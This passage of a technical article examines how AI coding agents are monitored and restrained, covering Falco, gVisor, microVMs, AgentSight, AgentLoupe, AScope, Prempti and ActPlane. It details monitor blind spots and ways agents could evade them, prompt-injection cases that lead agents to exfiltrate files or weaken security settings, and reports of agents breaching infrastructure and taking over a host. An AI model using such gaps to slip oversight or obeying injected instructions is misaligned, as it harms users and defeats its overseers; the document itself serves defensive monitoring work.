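A more relevant test used the automatic review mode in OpenAI's Codex, in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permissions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the sessions involved in the intrusion and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The report does not give the number of harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. In a separate experiment on prevention rather than detection, the company found that its production instructions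 and agent software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but the port-sweep alert had already given OpenAI two weeks' warning, so another alert would have helped only if it had led to a different decision.

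OpenAI's new procedure addresses that problem more directly. When the new monitoring sends an alert to the security, safety and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The port sweep in June was real, so under this procedure the responders would have had to pause the run.

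## What the kernel monitor does not see

The virtual machines that OpenAI now requires for high-risk model code have their own kernels, so a monitor in the host's kernel does not receive the agent's system calls. gVisor, a container sandbox from Google, has much the same effect without a virtual machine.

### One file read, with and without gVisor

gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls, process management, file systems and network stack in the Go programming language. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, it never passes a container's system call through to the host. The Sentry does make some host calls of its own, but they don't correspond one to one with the container's. If a program in the sandbox calls `getpid` to find out its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table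 and makes no host call at all. The sandbox's processes do not appear when an administrator runs `top` on the host.

The script `check_env.py` from the earlier example opens `.aws/credentials`. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel carries out the script's `openat` call, and Falco's probe records it. In gVisor, a filter in the host's kernel intercepts the call. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, the kernel then sends the calling thread a signal, which hands control to gVisor.

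The Sentry used to rely on a helper process, the Gofer, for all file operations. gVisor (2023) describes a newer arrangement in which the Gofer gives the Sentry a file descriptor for each mounted directory tree, and the Sentry finds and opens files relative to those descriptors. gVisor's *Filesystem* page says this is now the default.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor with default settings |
|---|---|---|
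| Kernel that carries out the script's `openat` | The host's | The Sentry |
| `openat` on the host | The script's own call | A separate call by the Sentry, if it needs a host file |
| Process in the host's record | `python3` | gVisor's sandbox process |
| Parent processes in the host's record | `bash`, then the agent | The processes that started gVisor |
| Path in the host's record | `.aws/credentials`, relative to the script's working directory | A path relative to a descriptor from the Gofer |
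| Later `read` on the host | By `python3` | By the Sentry, or none |

The credentials rule would be unreliable here. The descriptor came from another process, so Falco might not resolve the full path, and then the rule would not match. If Falco did get the path, the exception for `upload-report` would no longer work, because every file access in the sandbox comes from the same gVisor program. The permitted reader would therefore raise an alert too.

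Some reads leave even less evidence on the host. By default, gVisor puts changes to the container's root file system in an overlay and keeps the overlay's data in one hidden file. If the agent created the credentials file after the container started, no host process needs to open a file of that name. An administrator can also supply the image in EROFS, a read-only format that gVisor maps into the Sentry's memory. The Sentry then reads files from the image without making any host system calls.

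Process starts and connections are even harder to follow. Programs in the sandbox can call `execve` and `connect`, but gVisor's Sentry implements these calls itself and normally cannot make them on the host. A host monitor would therefore miss the many short-lived programs that a coding agent starts. Network traffic still leaves the sandbox as packets through a virtual network device, so a host firewall can record the destinations.

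### Falco's gVisor engine, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022, Sysdig's *Falco Threat Detection Extends to gVisor to Monitor Highly Sensitive Workloads* announced that Falco could now monitor containers running in gVisor. An engineer at Mercari, which used both tools, said the company had been unable to monitor those containers with Falco because Falco depended on the host's system calls.

In the integration that Guerra, Susini and Jiménez Miras (2022) describe, each sandbox had its own Sentry, which already handled nearly every system call the application made. The Sentry sent Falco a message about each call through a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on the same machine. Falco converted the message into the same kind of event that its kernel drivers produce, then checked it against the usual rules. In a test, running `touch /bin/foo` in a sandbox raised an alert with the command,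 the file, the parent shell and the container, most of which a host probe would have had trouble supplying.

The first release did not support every event. The developers concentrated on the events that the default rules used most and those Falco needed to track processes, files and connections. *Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) lists advantages of gVisor's interface, such as full paths for file descriptors and a container ID with each event.

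In the release notes for Falco 0.41.0, the maintainers said that gVisor support would move to a plugin "sooner or later". In 0.43.0 they deprecated the gVisor engine instead, for three reasons. They had evidence that few people used it, though the release notes give no numbers. gVisor also did not provide all the information needed for every event type, so the engine was never fully equivalent to the kernel drivers. And the engine required Protocol Buffers, a message format whose software library made Falco slower to build and harder to maintain. The maintainers removed the engine and the library in 0.44.0, and the release notes don't mention a replacement plugin.

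Before Falco removed its gVisor engine, its documentation encouraged gVisor users to switch to another engine, such as the modern eBPF probe. That is sensible for the ordinary containers on a machine, but for the sandboxes it brings back the problem Mercari described. Guerra and colleagues had built the gVisor engine because, they said, nobody could install an eBPF probe or kernel module inside gVisor.

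gVisor itself still provides the events. Its current documentation, gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, says the Sentry can report all system calls and other important events to a separate process, and that several sandboxes can share one such monitor. The package's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *seccheck* (2025), lists 973 trace points, the places in gVisor's code that can produce an event. For every system call, gVisor can report the six raw arguments. For many calls, but not all, it can also report details such as the file's path. This may be part of what Falco's maintainers meant by incomplete information.

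A company that runs agents in gVisor therefore needs another program to read these events. Upwind's *gvisor support* describes one commercial monitor that processes them alongside its eBPF events. A company could also keep an old version of Falco, but would miss later fixes. gVisor's tutorial for Falco sets up the connection with a command-line option that Falco 0.44.0 removed, so anyone who follows it with a current version will get an error.

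### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine that usually runs a single container or group of containers. Unlike gVisor, it boots a real Linux kernel, the guest kernel. Edera, a company that sells such a system, calls each isolated environment a zone. According to Edera's documentation, an application's system calls go to the zone's guest kernel, and only input and output require calls to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines.

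If `check_env.py` ran in a microVM, the guest kernel would open the credentials file. A host monitor might record at most a read from the large file that serves as the guest's disk. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that a guest kernel may also keep disk data in its own memory, so a second read of the credentials might not reach the host.

A monitor has to run in the guest kernel to record a file's name and the process that opened it. Edera says eBPF tools work in its zones if the zone's kernel supports eBPF. Falco's modern probe could presumably run there, but each zone would need its own copy, which would add to the roughly 64 MiB of memory overhead that Edera reports for each workload.

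Edera's documentation compares its product with gVisor and lists eBPF support as an advantage. The comparison is less fair where it says gVisor's Sentry is not a kernel and shows system calls passing through it to the host. gVisor's developers call the Sentry an application kernel and say it passes no calls through. Both companies' documents agree, however, that the application's own calls do not run on the host's kernel, which is the point that matters for monitoring.

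An agent can also stop a monitor inside a microVM guest more easily, because root access to the guest may be enough. In an ordinary container, an agent with root access still has to escape the container before it can stop a monitor on the host. The monitor in the guest should therefore send its records out immediately, and the host should keep its own record of the guest's network traffic.

### What happens when the buffer is full

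Even in an ordinary container, Falco loses events if it reads the ring buffer too slowly. The system call still goes ahead, but Falco has no record of it.

How soon the buffer fills depends on its size and on how much faster events arrive than Falco can process them. Suppose a coding agent starts a large build that produces 300,000 events a second, and Falco can process 200,000. Suppose also that each record takes up 200 bytes and the buffer holds 8 million bytes.

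```
time to fill = buffer size / ((arrival rate − processing rate) × record size)
             = 8,000,000 / ((300,000 − 200,000) × 200)
             = 0.4 seconds
```

If the burst lasts two seconds, the buffer is full for the last 1.6 seconds and Falco loses 160,000 of the 600,000 events, or about 27%. A buffer twice as large would reduce the loss to 120,000 events. Collecting a third fewer events would prevent the loss, because Falco could then keep up. A larger buffer helps with short bursts but only delays the losses if the load stays too high.

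If the probe cannot write the record of `check_env.py` opening the credentials file, the rule has nothing to check and Falco misses the match. Falco also builds its process table from these events, so a lost event can affect how it handles later ones. If it loses the event that introduced the shell, it may be unable to link the Python script to the agent, and a rule that depends on process lineage can fail even when the record of the file access arrives. If Falco misses an `openat` call, it may have no file name for a later read through descriptor 3.

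Falco can repair the table through `/proc` or BPF iterators while the process is still running, but it cannot recover the lost event, so an alert that the event should have triggered during the burst never fires.

Several counters show when losses have occurred. Datadog, whose monitoring service collects Falco's metrics, lists separate counts for all events dropped in the kernel, those dropped because of the buffer, and those lost because Falco's thread table was full. The documentation for Falco 0.37.1 also lists counts of thread lookups that missed the cache and stored events that Falco failed to retrieve. In 0.44.0, the maintainers added optional counters for the BPF iterators, which can also drop events.

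According to the documentation for Falco 0.33.1, an administrator can set Falco to ignore dropped events, log a message, raise an alert or shut down. Shutting down makes the failure hard to overlook but leaves the machine unmonitored, so an alert is usually the better choice. An investigator can also use the alert to identify a period when the absence of other alerts is weak evidence that nothing happened.

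To reduce event loss, Falco's troubleshooting guide recommends changing the buffer size, collecting fewer system calls, simplifying the rules and trying Falco without plugins. Slow rules can contribute to event loss because a single thread processes the main event stream. Falco 0.44.0 prepared the code for multiple threads but did not yet enable them.

Some machines produce events faster than Falco can handle them, so some events are lost. In a GitHub discussion, a user added system calls to the collected set in stages, and Falco began losing events at the third stage. Doubling the buffer size and having more processors share each buffer made no apparent difference. The machine was producing more than 21 million events a second, a rate that Falco could not yet handle, according to the reply.

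gVisor's designers made a different trade-off. The Sentry can retry when a monitor does not accept an event, and it counts the events it eventually drops. But the *seccheck* documentation warns that many retries can significantly delay the application. The kernel's ring buffer loses the record instead.

### Events that no rule covers

An event can reach Falco intact and still raise no alert. Suppose a prompt injection leads a coding agent to change a project's build script so that the next build publishes a secret key. The agent edits files in that directory all day, so the change looks like ordinary work and probably matches no rule. The version-control history is better evidence, because a reviewer can read the altered line before anyone runs the build.

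By default, Falco collects only the system calls that the loaded rules use, plus a few that it needs for its own tables. If no rule uses a call, an investigator may later find no trace of it, even in a recording that Falco made at the time.

Falco's drivers must also support a system call before anyone can write a rule about it. Linux programs can keep passwords and tokens in the kernel's key store, which they reach through the `keyctl` call. Falco's drivers could not record that call until version 0.44.0. Before then, a rule about credential files would not have detected an agent taking a token from the key store, though the agent's log of tool calls might have shown the command.

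Researchers have reported paths through the kernel that some monitors did not cover. An administrator can look for these gaps by performing a harmless version of each important action and checking that the monitor records it. Falco's event generator can do this, but the result applies only to the setup tested. The administrator should therefore repeat the test in every type of container the company uses, including gVisor and microVMs, and again during a heavy build to see whether Falco drops the events.

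These tests need repeating after each upgrade, because a new kernel can break a working probe. Falco 0.44.0 added support for Linux 7.0 and fixed eBPF verifier problems on kernels 6.19 and later. Rule updates may also arrive later than an administrator expects. Falco's management tool now checks for new rules once a week by default instead of every six hours, partly because the frequent checks were exceeding the download server's limits. It makes sense to update by hand after an urgent fix.

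### Actions on a remote service

An agent may do its most serious damage on another machine. For example, an agent that manages a research team's cloud storage may have permission to connect to the provider's interface. If it makes a private dataset public, the local kernel handles an encrypted connection to an approved address, which looks almost the same as listing the team's files. General Analysis's attack on the Supabase database also did its damage on another machine.

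Sandboxing does not solve the problem. gVisor's developers say an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program still has access to whatever the administrator allowed the sandbox to reach. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for securing agents, adds that an agent with access to both a sensitive file and an outgoing connection can read the file and repeat its contents over the connection. The paper treats that combination of permissions as a leak, regardless of what the agent has sent.

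The provider's audit log is the best additional source, since it should record which account changed the dataset's permissions and when. It is much more useful if the agent has its own account. If the agent uses a developer's credentials, the log will show the developer's account, and someone will have to compare its timestamps with the local process record.

### Computation without a revealing system call

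A program can process data it already holds in memory without making system calls. Suppose an attacker replaces the weights of a company's language model with a version that recommends insecure code. Once the model server has loaded the new weights, it makes the same system calls as before to receive requests and return text, so the monitor cannot detect the swap from those calls. The same problem applies to computation on a GPU.

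A monitor might have caught the attacker replacing the file on this machine. If the attacker replaced it on another machine before the download, the local kernel's record starts with a normal download. Moving the server to gVisor would not add the missing information, because gVisor intercepts system calls and certain memory faults, but not a program's ordinary computation.

The company can instead compute a cryptographic hash of the weights before loading them and compare it with a trusted value. This detects any change to the file but not a problem that was already in the original model. To find such a problem, the company would need to record the model's answers and regularly ask the model questions to which the company already knows the safe answers.

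### A compromised host kernel

Falco relies on the host's kernel for all its evidence from system calls. An attacker who controls that kernel can remove the probe, suppress selected records or supply false ones, so the log might show nothing unusual.

Host takeover is a realistic concern with agents in hacking tests, since OpenAI's agents took over a machine running one of their containers. An investigator could not rely only on records left on such a machine.

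Records that have left the machine are safer, provided the agent cannot reach the system that stores them. Falco can send alerts off the machine as they occur, which may preserve a record of the events before the takeover. After the takeover, the investigator needs a source outside the machine, such as the firewall that exposed ROME's traffic. A firewall cannot identify the process behind a connection, but an intruder in the host's kernel would have to attack the firewall separately.

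Stronger isolation reduces the chance that an agent reaches the host's kernel. Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, compared with one for containers that use a kernel such as gVisor's. Docker has far more users and has probably attracted more scrutiny, so these numbers exaggerate the difference. gVisor's design is a better argument for using it, because an attacker would have to exploit both its kernel, the Sentry, and the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

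gVisor's monitoring events come from the Sentry, which can itself be compromised. gVisor's guidance is that developers of monitors should assume this has already happened. A monitor should therefore treat each message from the Sentry as untrusted input, and an investigator should compare the messages with the packets that left the sandbox.

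## AgentSight: linking an agent's instructions to its system calls

Even a complete kernel record of an agent's actions does not show why the agent took them. AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025, looks for the reason in the agent's conversation with its model and tries to match that conversation to the system calls.

### Two identical writes

Suppose a developer works behind a company proxy that interferes with `npm`, the JavaScript package manager. She asks a coding agent to switch off `npm`'s certificate check for one project. The agent runs `echo "strict-ssl=false" >> .npmrc`, so a shell opens the settings file `.npmrc` and appends 17 bytes.

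In a second session, she only asks why an installation fails. The agent searches the web and reads a page containing a hidden instruction to run the same command. With the check off, `npm` no longer verifies that it is connected to the real package registry, so an attacker on the network may be able to supply malicious code.

Both shells have the same parent, open the same path and write the same bytes, so no Falco rule can distinguish the two writes. The sessions differ only in the input the model received before it generated the command, which makes them an extreme case of the semantic gap.

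### Capturing the conversation and the actions

AgentSight reads the agent's encrypted traffic with its model by placing uprobes on `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. It captures the agent's requests from `SSL_write` and the model's replies from `SSL_read`. Models usually send a reply in many small pieces, which AgentSight puts back together.

Agents generally resend the conversation so far with each request. The text captured in the second session would therefore include the developer's question, the web page with its hidden instruction, and the command that followed.

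A separate eBPF program records system activity. It uses a tracepoint that fires when a program starts, and kprobes on calls such as `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that do not descend from the agent, which greatly reduces the amount of data.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI run on executables with their own built-in copies of the encryption library, so a probe on the system's shared copy captures nothing from them. The current documentation by Zheng and colleagues describes how AgentSight finds the encryption functions inside those executables. AgentSight cannot trace the Cursor editor through eBPF, partly because it does not interpret the format of Cursor's messages. Instead, it reads the session files that Cursor writes, which makes its monitoring less independent of the agent.

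### Three signals for one link

AgentSight now has a stream of model responses and a stream of system events, and it has to match the responses to the events they led to.

AgentSight starts with process lineage, which ties an action to the agent. But an agent may receive hundreds of responses in a session, and lineage alone is often not enough to identify which one led to the action.

AgentSight uses timing to narrow down which response an action belongs to. It associates the two if the action follows the response within a short window, which the implementation sets at 100–500 milliseconds. This works for the start of a shell command, but a test suite may keep opening files for ten minutes, long after the window has closed.

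AgentSight also compares text. If a response mentions `.npmrc` and a shell then opens a file of that name, that is good evidence of a link. This comparison would presumably miss the link if the command contained an encoded path that the shell decoded later.

Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that the three signals together definitively establish causal relationships. In a continuation of the second session, for example, the model's response contains instructions to change `.npmrc` and then run `npm install`, while a development server that the agent started ten minutes earlier is still running.

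| Time after response | Event | Descends from agent | Within 500 ms | Text matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | `bash` starts with the command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 45 ms | `bash` opens `.npmrc` for writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 210 ms | The development server opens `.aws/credentials` | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2,300 ms | A package's install script connects to an outside address | Yes | No | No |

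The first two links are clear. The last is also clear, even though it fails two of the tests, because the install script descends from the same `bash` process that ran the command.

It is unclear what caused the server to read the credentials file. The server may have restarted when a project file changed and read its cloud keys again, or it may renew its login every few minutes and happened to do so then. Process lineage links the read to the older response that started the server, but the timing suggests the latest one.

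Linking the file read to the latest response makes the session look like theft, because the read then falls between a malicious instruction and an outside connection. The read looks like routine server activity if it is linked to the older response instead. An investigator could check whether the server had opened the file at regular intervals before. The AgentSight paper gives no rule for weighing signals that disagree.

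### The second model and one attack

AgentSight sends each assembled trace to a second language model, which is prompted to act as a security analyst and returns a written explanation and a confidence score. This model could in principle flag that nobody asked for the certificate check to be turned off, even without a rule about `.npmrc`. The review runs separately from the agent's work, so it does not delay the agent or prevent the action.

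Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a staged attack. They told an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page. A hidden prompt on the page presented a command as a necessary build step. The agent ran the command, which read `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, and sent it to a collection server.

AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

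The example suits the method. Many ordinary programs read `/etc/passwd`, for instance to look up the username for a user ID, so a rule against reading it would raise constant false alarms. A monitor could recognize the upload as an attack only by comparing it with the request to build a C project.

But one detected attack is not enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The paper's other two demonstrations involve an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and six coding agents that interfered with each other, so they don't help estimate either rate.

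The second model can also make mistakes. It may accept a wrong link, such as the credentials read in the example, and write a convincing explanation for it. It also reads the hidden text that manipulated the first model, and that text might manipulate it too. Its confidence score is the model's own estimate, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten such alerts are correct.

### How much AgentSight slows an agent

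The overhead test ran Claude Code on three tasks, with three monitored and three unmonitored runs of each. With AgentSight, understanding a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code took 4.9% longer, and compiling a repository took 0.4% longer. The average is 2.9%, reported in the paper's abstract as "less than 3%", but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%.

Three runs are few for a task whose duration depends on how quickly a model replies. In the code-writing task, AgentSight added 1.1 seconds to a run of about 22.5 seconds, and a slow reply could account for much of that increase. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AgentSight again on similar tasks, five times each, and report the results in *AgentLoupe* beside those for AgentLoupe, their own later monitor.

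| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The machines, model versions and repositories differed, so the two AgentSight columns are not strictly comparable. Both show an overhead of a few per cent, but the task with the highest overhead differs. With one of its functions switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster, which shows how noisy these small differences are.

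### A database of everyone's prompts

If an agent opens a file of customer complaints and sends the text to the model, AgentSight may record the complaints themselves, while a system-call monitor may record only that the file was opened. AgentSight's documentation warns that captured data can include prompts, responses, file paths and message headers, and tells users to treat the logs and databases as sensitive.

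Headers need particular care because those sent to a model usually contain the token that identifies the account to be billed. Someone who copied the monitoring database might therefore get a working token and months of conversations. By default, the `record` command saves its database in the current directory, which may be the project the agent is working on. A company would do better to store the database where the agent can't access it and to delete old sessions.

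The second model receives another copy of the developer's prompts and whatever the agent read. If the model runs on an outside service, the service's provider receives that data too. Running the model in-house avoids this, though a smaller model may make more mistakes. Removing passwords before the review would also help, but removing too much could hide evidence of a theft.

### An attack that starts after the agent has stopped

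AgentSight's filter and time window can both miss actions that an agent schedules for later. Bao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to write a script, `payload.sh`, and schedule it with cron, the Linux service for timed jobs. An hour later, cron runs the script, which gives the attacker a remote shell. The cron process is not a descendant of the agent's process, so the filter discards these events. Even without the filter, they would fall far outside the half-second time window.

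When AgentLoupe captures a new prompt, its eBPF program assigns a numeric label to the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the label, and a file receives it when a labeled process writes to the file. A process that later opens or executes that file also receives the label, as do the process's network connections. In the cron example, the label passes from the prompt to `payload.sh`, then to the shell that cron starts, and finally to the connection.

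Such labels can spread so widely that they tell users very little. A backup program that opens every file would pick up labels from all over the machine and might pass them on to its archives. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each independent prompt a new number. If an agent has read a labelled file before it receives a new prompt, AgentLoupe links the old and new numbers but keeps them separate. Users can also exclude noisy paths or let labels expire.

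The researchers tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the cron attack, it recorded 165 log entries and linked the remote shell to the conversation that had produced the script. In the other, one session wrote a malicious instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and an agent followed it in a later session. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. A reviewing model rated both attacks as serious threats, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

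Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels create false links or miss real ones. Their claim that AgentSight would fail on both attacks is based on AgentSight's design, since they compared only the running times of the two systems. The claim is convincing for the cron case. Still, labels automate a search that an investigator could do by hand, by looking for `payload.sh` in an ordinary log of file writes and finding that the agent had created it.

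Agent-Warden, the monitor by Cui and colleagues, also follows files from one process to another, but it doesn't read prompts. It marks a process or file as connected to the agent without recording which instruction was responsible. The mark passes from a parent process to its child, from a process to a file it writes, and from a file to a process that reads it. It also passes from a child to its parent when the child exits, in case the parent uses the child's work.

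In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the machine then read it. Langfuse, which records what an agent program reports about itself, had no record of the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole sequence in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two system versions and two processor types. Because every run repeated the same prepared scenario, the results show that the mechanism works reliably in that scenario but don't establish that it works on a variety of attacks. Agent-Warden added 0.2–3.5% overhead under a synthetic load of rapid process and file operations.

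Cui and colleagues note that passing a mark to the parent can create false links. The system also misses file access through shared memory and `io_uring`, a Linux interface for submitting operations in batches. Its marks on files disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes when memory runs short. A malicious cron job that first ran after a restart would therefore appear unconnected to the agent.

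Agent-Warden may still be the better choice for a company that cannot store its developers' conversations. Although it could not tell the two `.npmrc` writes apart, it could show that the agent had written a file someone found a week later.

### Testing the combined record

AScope comes closer to a measurement of accuracy. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how AScope joins logs from the agent program with process, file and network events in a graph. It scores the paths that involve sensitive data or untrusted destinations and gives the highest-scoring ones to a supervising model, which checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether they send secrets to untrusted places and whether any step gains unauthorised privileges.

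The researchers built ten attack scenarios with several cooperating agents and marked the malicious paths by hand. Of 23 such paths, AScope found 13, missed 10 and reported three that were not in the answer key. The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

```
F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false)
   = 2 × 13 / (2 × 13 + 10 + 3)
   = 66.7%
```

It did better on individual nodes, such as a process, file or agent involved in the attack. It found 55 of 72 and reported two false ones, for an F1 score of 85.3%. A model that received the raw logs and the same detection policy, but no graph, scored 21.9%. This is good evidence that linking the events helps, at least in these ten scenarios. The tests ran on Windows 11, so they provide little evidence about the quality of eBPF data from Linux containers.

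A larger test used recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark that has no operating-system events. AScope flagged 284 of the 288 sessions in which the injection had succeeded, but also 81 of the 357 (22.7%) in which the injection had not. AlignmentCheck, an existing detector that used the same reviewing model, caught the same number of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the unsuccessful ones.

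Every session in this test contained an attempted injection, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates for everyday work. An administrator might also want to be alerted to a failed attempt. The ten scenarios also each contained an attack. Cai and colleagues add that the supervising model's judgements may vary with the model and the prompt. Depending on the model, a scenario of about 2,000 log entries took between 52 and 197 seconds to process, long after a stolen key would have left the machine.

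*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* has much more data and does include harmless work. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent, each in a new Docker container. For each session, they saved the agent's conversation, the tool descriptions and a system-call trace from `strace`, a debugging tool that does not use eBPF. The attacks followed 17 threat models, including tampered tool packages, poisoned files and malicious requests from the user.

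They then trained and tested detectors on the conversation data, the system calls or both. System calls alone helped separate malicious sessions from harmless ones, but detectors that used both sources generally did better than those that used either one. Each source was weak on some attacks that the other revealed. For example, the conversation may look normal while a tampered package steals a credentials file, and an instruction that only biases the agent's next answer may cause no unusual system calls.

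The definition of an attack probably inflates the detectors' scores. A session counted as malicious only if the attack's expected effect appeared in the recorded evidence. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one. When they also counted sessions in which the malicious material was present but never used, the score fell by between 0.08 and 0.18, depending on the detector and the evidence. The drop is understandable, since unused material leaves little to detect.

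### Decisions that need context

Some researchers want systems that judge each action before it happens, and missing context is a more serious problem for these systems. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies such systems. A working group is developing the specification further, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's page of the same name.

The specification separates forbidden actions, which the system always blocks, from actions that depend on context. For example, an agent may be allowed to query a customer database and send email, but reading customers' personal details and then emailing an outside address may be a breach. Conversely, deleting database records looks dangerous, but the user may have asked the agent to clear out yesterday's test data. If the system cannot tell whether an action is acceptable, it should hold the action until it has more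 information.

Errico argues that a kernel monitor alone cannot make these decisions. It records system calls such as `connect` and `write`, but not the task they carry out, such as "send this report to the leadership team", and it has no access to the user's request. The specification therefore bars vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

AgentSight qualifies this argument slightly. It uses eBPF to capture the conversation that system calls don't contain, so the limit applies to system-call evidence, not to eBPF itself. But its judgement comes after the action, so it doesn't meet the specification's main requirement either. A system that met that requirement would have to pause the agent until it had a verdict on the user's intent, and that verdict could be wrong.

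The case for kernel rules is that some actions are unacceptable whatever the user asked for, such as connecting to a known malware server or, for a test agent, trying to read the host's password hashes. Errico accepts this and recommends eBPF as a backstop against forbidden actions, because it would be harder for an agent to bypass than controls in the agent's own program.

A kernel rule would probably miss an order to delete a production database, one of the specification's examples, if the database runs on another machine.

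A company can also avoid decisions that depend on context, for example by forbidding every process in the agent's container to write to `.npmrc`. This rule would stop the injected command without any analysis of the conversation, but it would also block the change the developer had asked for, so she would have to make it herself. That is a small inconvenience for one settings file, but the same rule for source code would stop a coding agent from editing code at all.

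## Prempti and ActPlane: blocking actions before they take effect

Suppose a coding agent works on a machine where the directory `/data/results` is a mounted cloud storage bucket, so files in the bucket look like local files. The user asks the agent to free disk space, and it runs `rm /data/results/run-41.csv`. The kernel removes the file, and the storage software deletes the original from the bucket.

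Falco's probe writes its record as the system call finishes, so the file is gone before any rule can match. The owner can revoke a stolen key after an alert, but an alert about this deletion helps only if the bucket keeps old versions or someone stops the agent before it deletes the next file. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule drawn from Cloudflare's moltworker project that forbids an agent to delete files from a directory like this one, because deleting a file there deletes it from the bucket.

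The deletion could be stopped at two points. The agent program can check the tool call before running `rm`, or the kernel can refuse the request that `rm` makes. Prempti works at the first point and ActPlane at the second.

### Prempti's verdict on a tool call

The Falco project introduced Prempti on 12 May 2026, according to CNCF, and still labels it an experimental preview. Prempti runs on the developer's machine as an ordinary program under the developer's account. It uses Falco's rule engine without a kernel driver, so it does not use eBPF. At release, it supported only Claude Code, with Codex support planned.

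In *Introducing Prempti*, Grasso explains that when the model outputs a tool call for a shell command or a file operation, the agent program calls Prempti's hook before running it. An interceptor then sends the details to Falco through a Unix socket, and Falco turns them into an event with fields such as `tool.name`, `tool.input_command` and `tool.file_path`. The rule engine checks the event and returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" lets the call proceed, "deny" blocks it and sends the agent the reason, and "ask" leaves the decision to the user.

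The rule below, adapted from Grasso's example, blocks commands that feed text straight into a shell, a common way to run a script from the internet without reading it.

```yaml
- rule: Deny Piped Shell Input
  desc: A shell command passes its output to a shell interpreter
  condition: >
    (tool.input_command contains "| bash"
     or tool.input_command contains "| sh")
    and tool.name = "Bash"
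  output: >
    Blocked a pipe into a shell (%tool.input_command)
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
```

The last line makes the verdict a denial. Taken alone, the rule would treat four commands as follows:

```
curl -s https://example.com/setup.sh | bash                   deny
curl -s https://example.com/setup.sh |bash                    allow
curl -so setup.sh https://example.com/setup.sh; bash setup.sh allow
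cat release.tar.gz | sha256sum                                deny
```

The second command does the same as the first but has no space after the pipe. CNCF's longer version of the rule catches that spelling but misses the third command, which saves the script before running it. The fourth command only computes a checksum, a sensible precaution before installing something. Both versions of the rule block it because `| sha256sum` begins with `| sh`.

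Shell commands are hard to judge because the rule has to search free text. Prempti can judge an action more easily when the agent uses a dedicated tool for reading or writing files, because the path then has its own field. Rosland's *Introducing Prempti* (2026), a Sysdig post, shows Claude Code trying to write `random_number.txt` to `~/.ssh`. Prempti blocks the write, and the agent receives a message that the path is sensitive.

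Prempti enforces its verdicts in guardrails mode, the default. In monitor mode it evaluates the same rules and keeps the same log but lets every call go ahead, so `run-41.csv` would still disappear. Grasso recommends running a few sessions in monitor mode first, so that developers can find rules like the one that blocks checksums before those rules interrupt anyone.

### Where the tool call ends

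Prempti's maintainers acknowledge that it checks the tool call that the agent declares, not the system calls that follow. In Grasso's example, an agent compiles a malicious program and runs it. Falco's rule engine receives the text `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, but nothing about what the program does. Similarly, if the agent puts the deletion in a script called `cleanup.py`, the tool call that runs it contains only `python3 cleanup.py`.

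Grasso also says that Prempti is not a sandbox and a determined agent might find a path the hook does not cover. Prempti's own files may be one weak point. According to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, Prempti keeps custom rules in the user's home directory, and a single command switches it to monitor mode. A script the agent launches runs under the same account, so it could presumably edit the rules or switch the mode. The maintainers recommend running Prempti alongside a sandbox and using Falco's eBPF probe to record what programs do.

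### Rules from the agent, enforced by the kernel

ActPlane, published in June 2026 by a team that overlaps with AgentSight's, runs its checks in the kernel. Its design starts from the instruction files that developers write for agents. Zheng and colleagues collected these files from 64 popular code repositories and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or restrict an action. About 45% could be checked from operating-system events, including 16% that depended on several events. Most of the rest were about file contents.

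Many of the instructions were too vague to enforce directly. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, does not give the test command. ActPlane's answer is to have an agent write the precise rule, since it has already read the repository. Here are two rules in ActPlane's language, adapted from the paper's examples:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule keep-results:
  block unlink "/data/results/**" if AGENT
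  because "This directory is the live bucket. Ask the user."

rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
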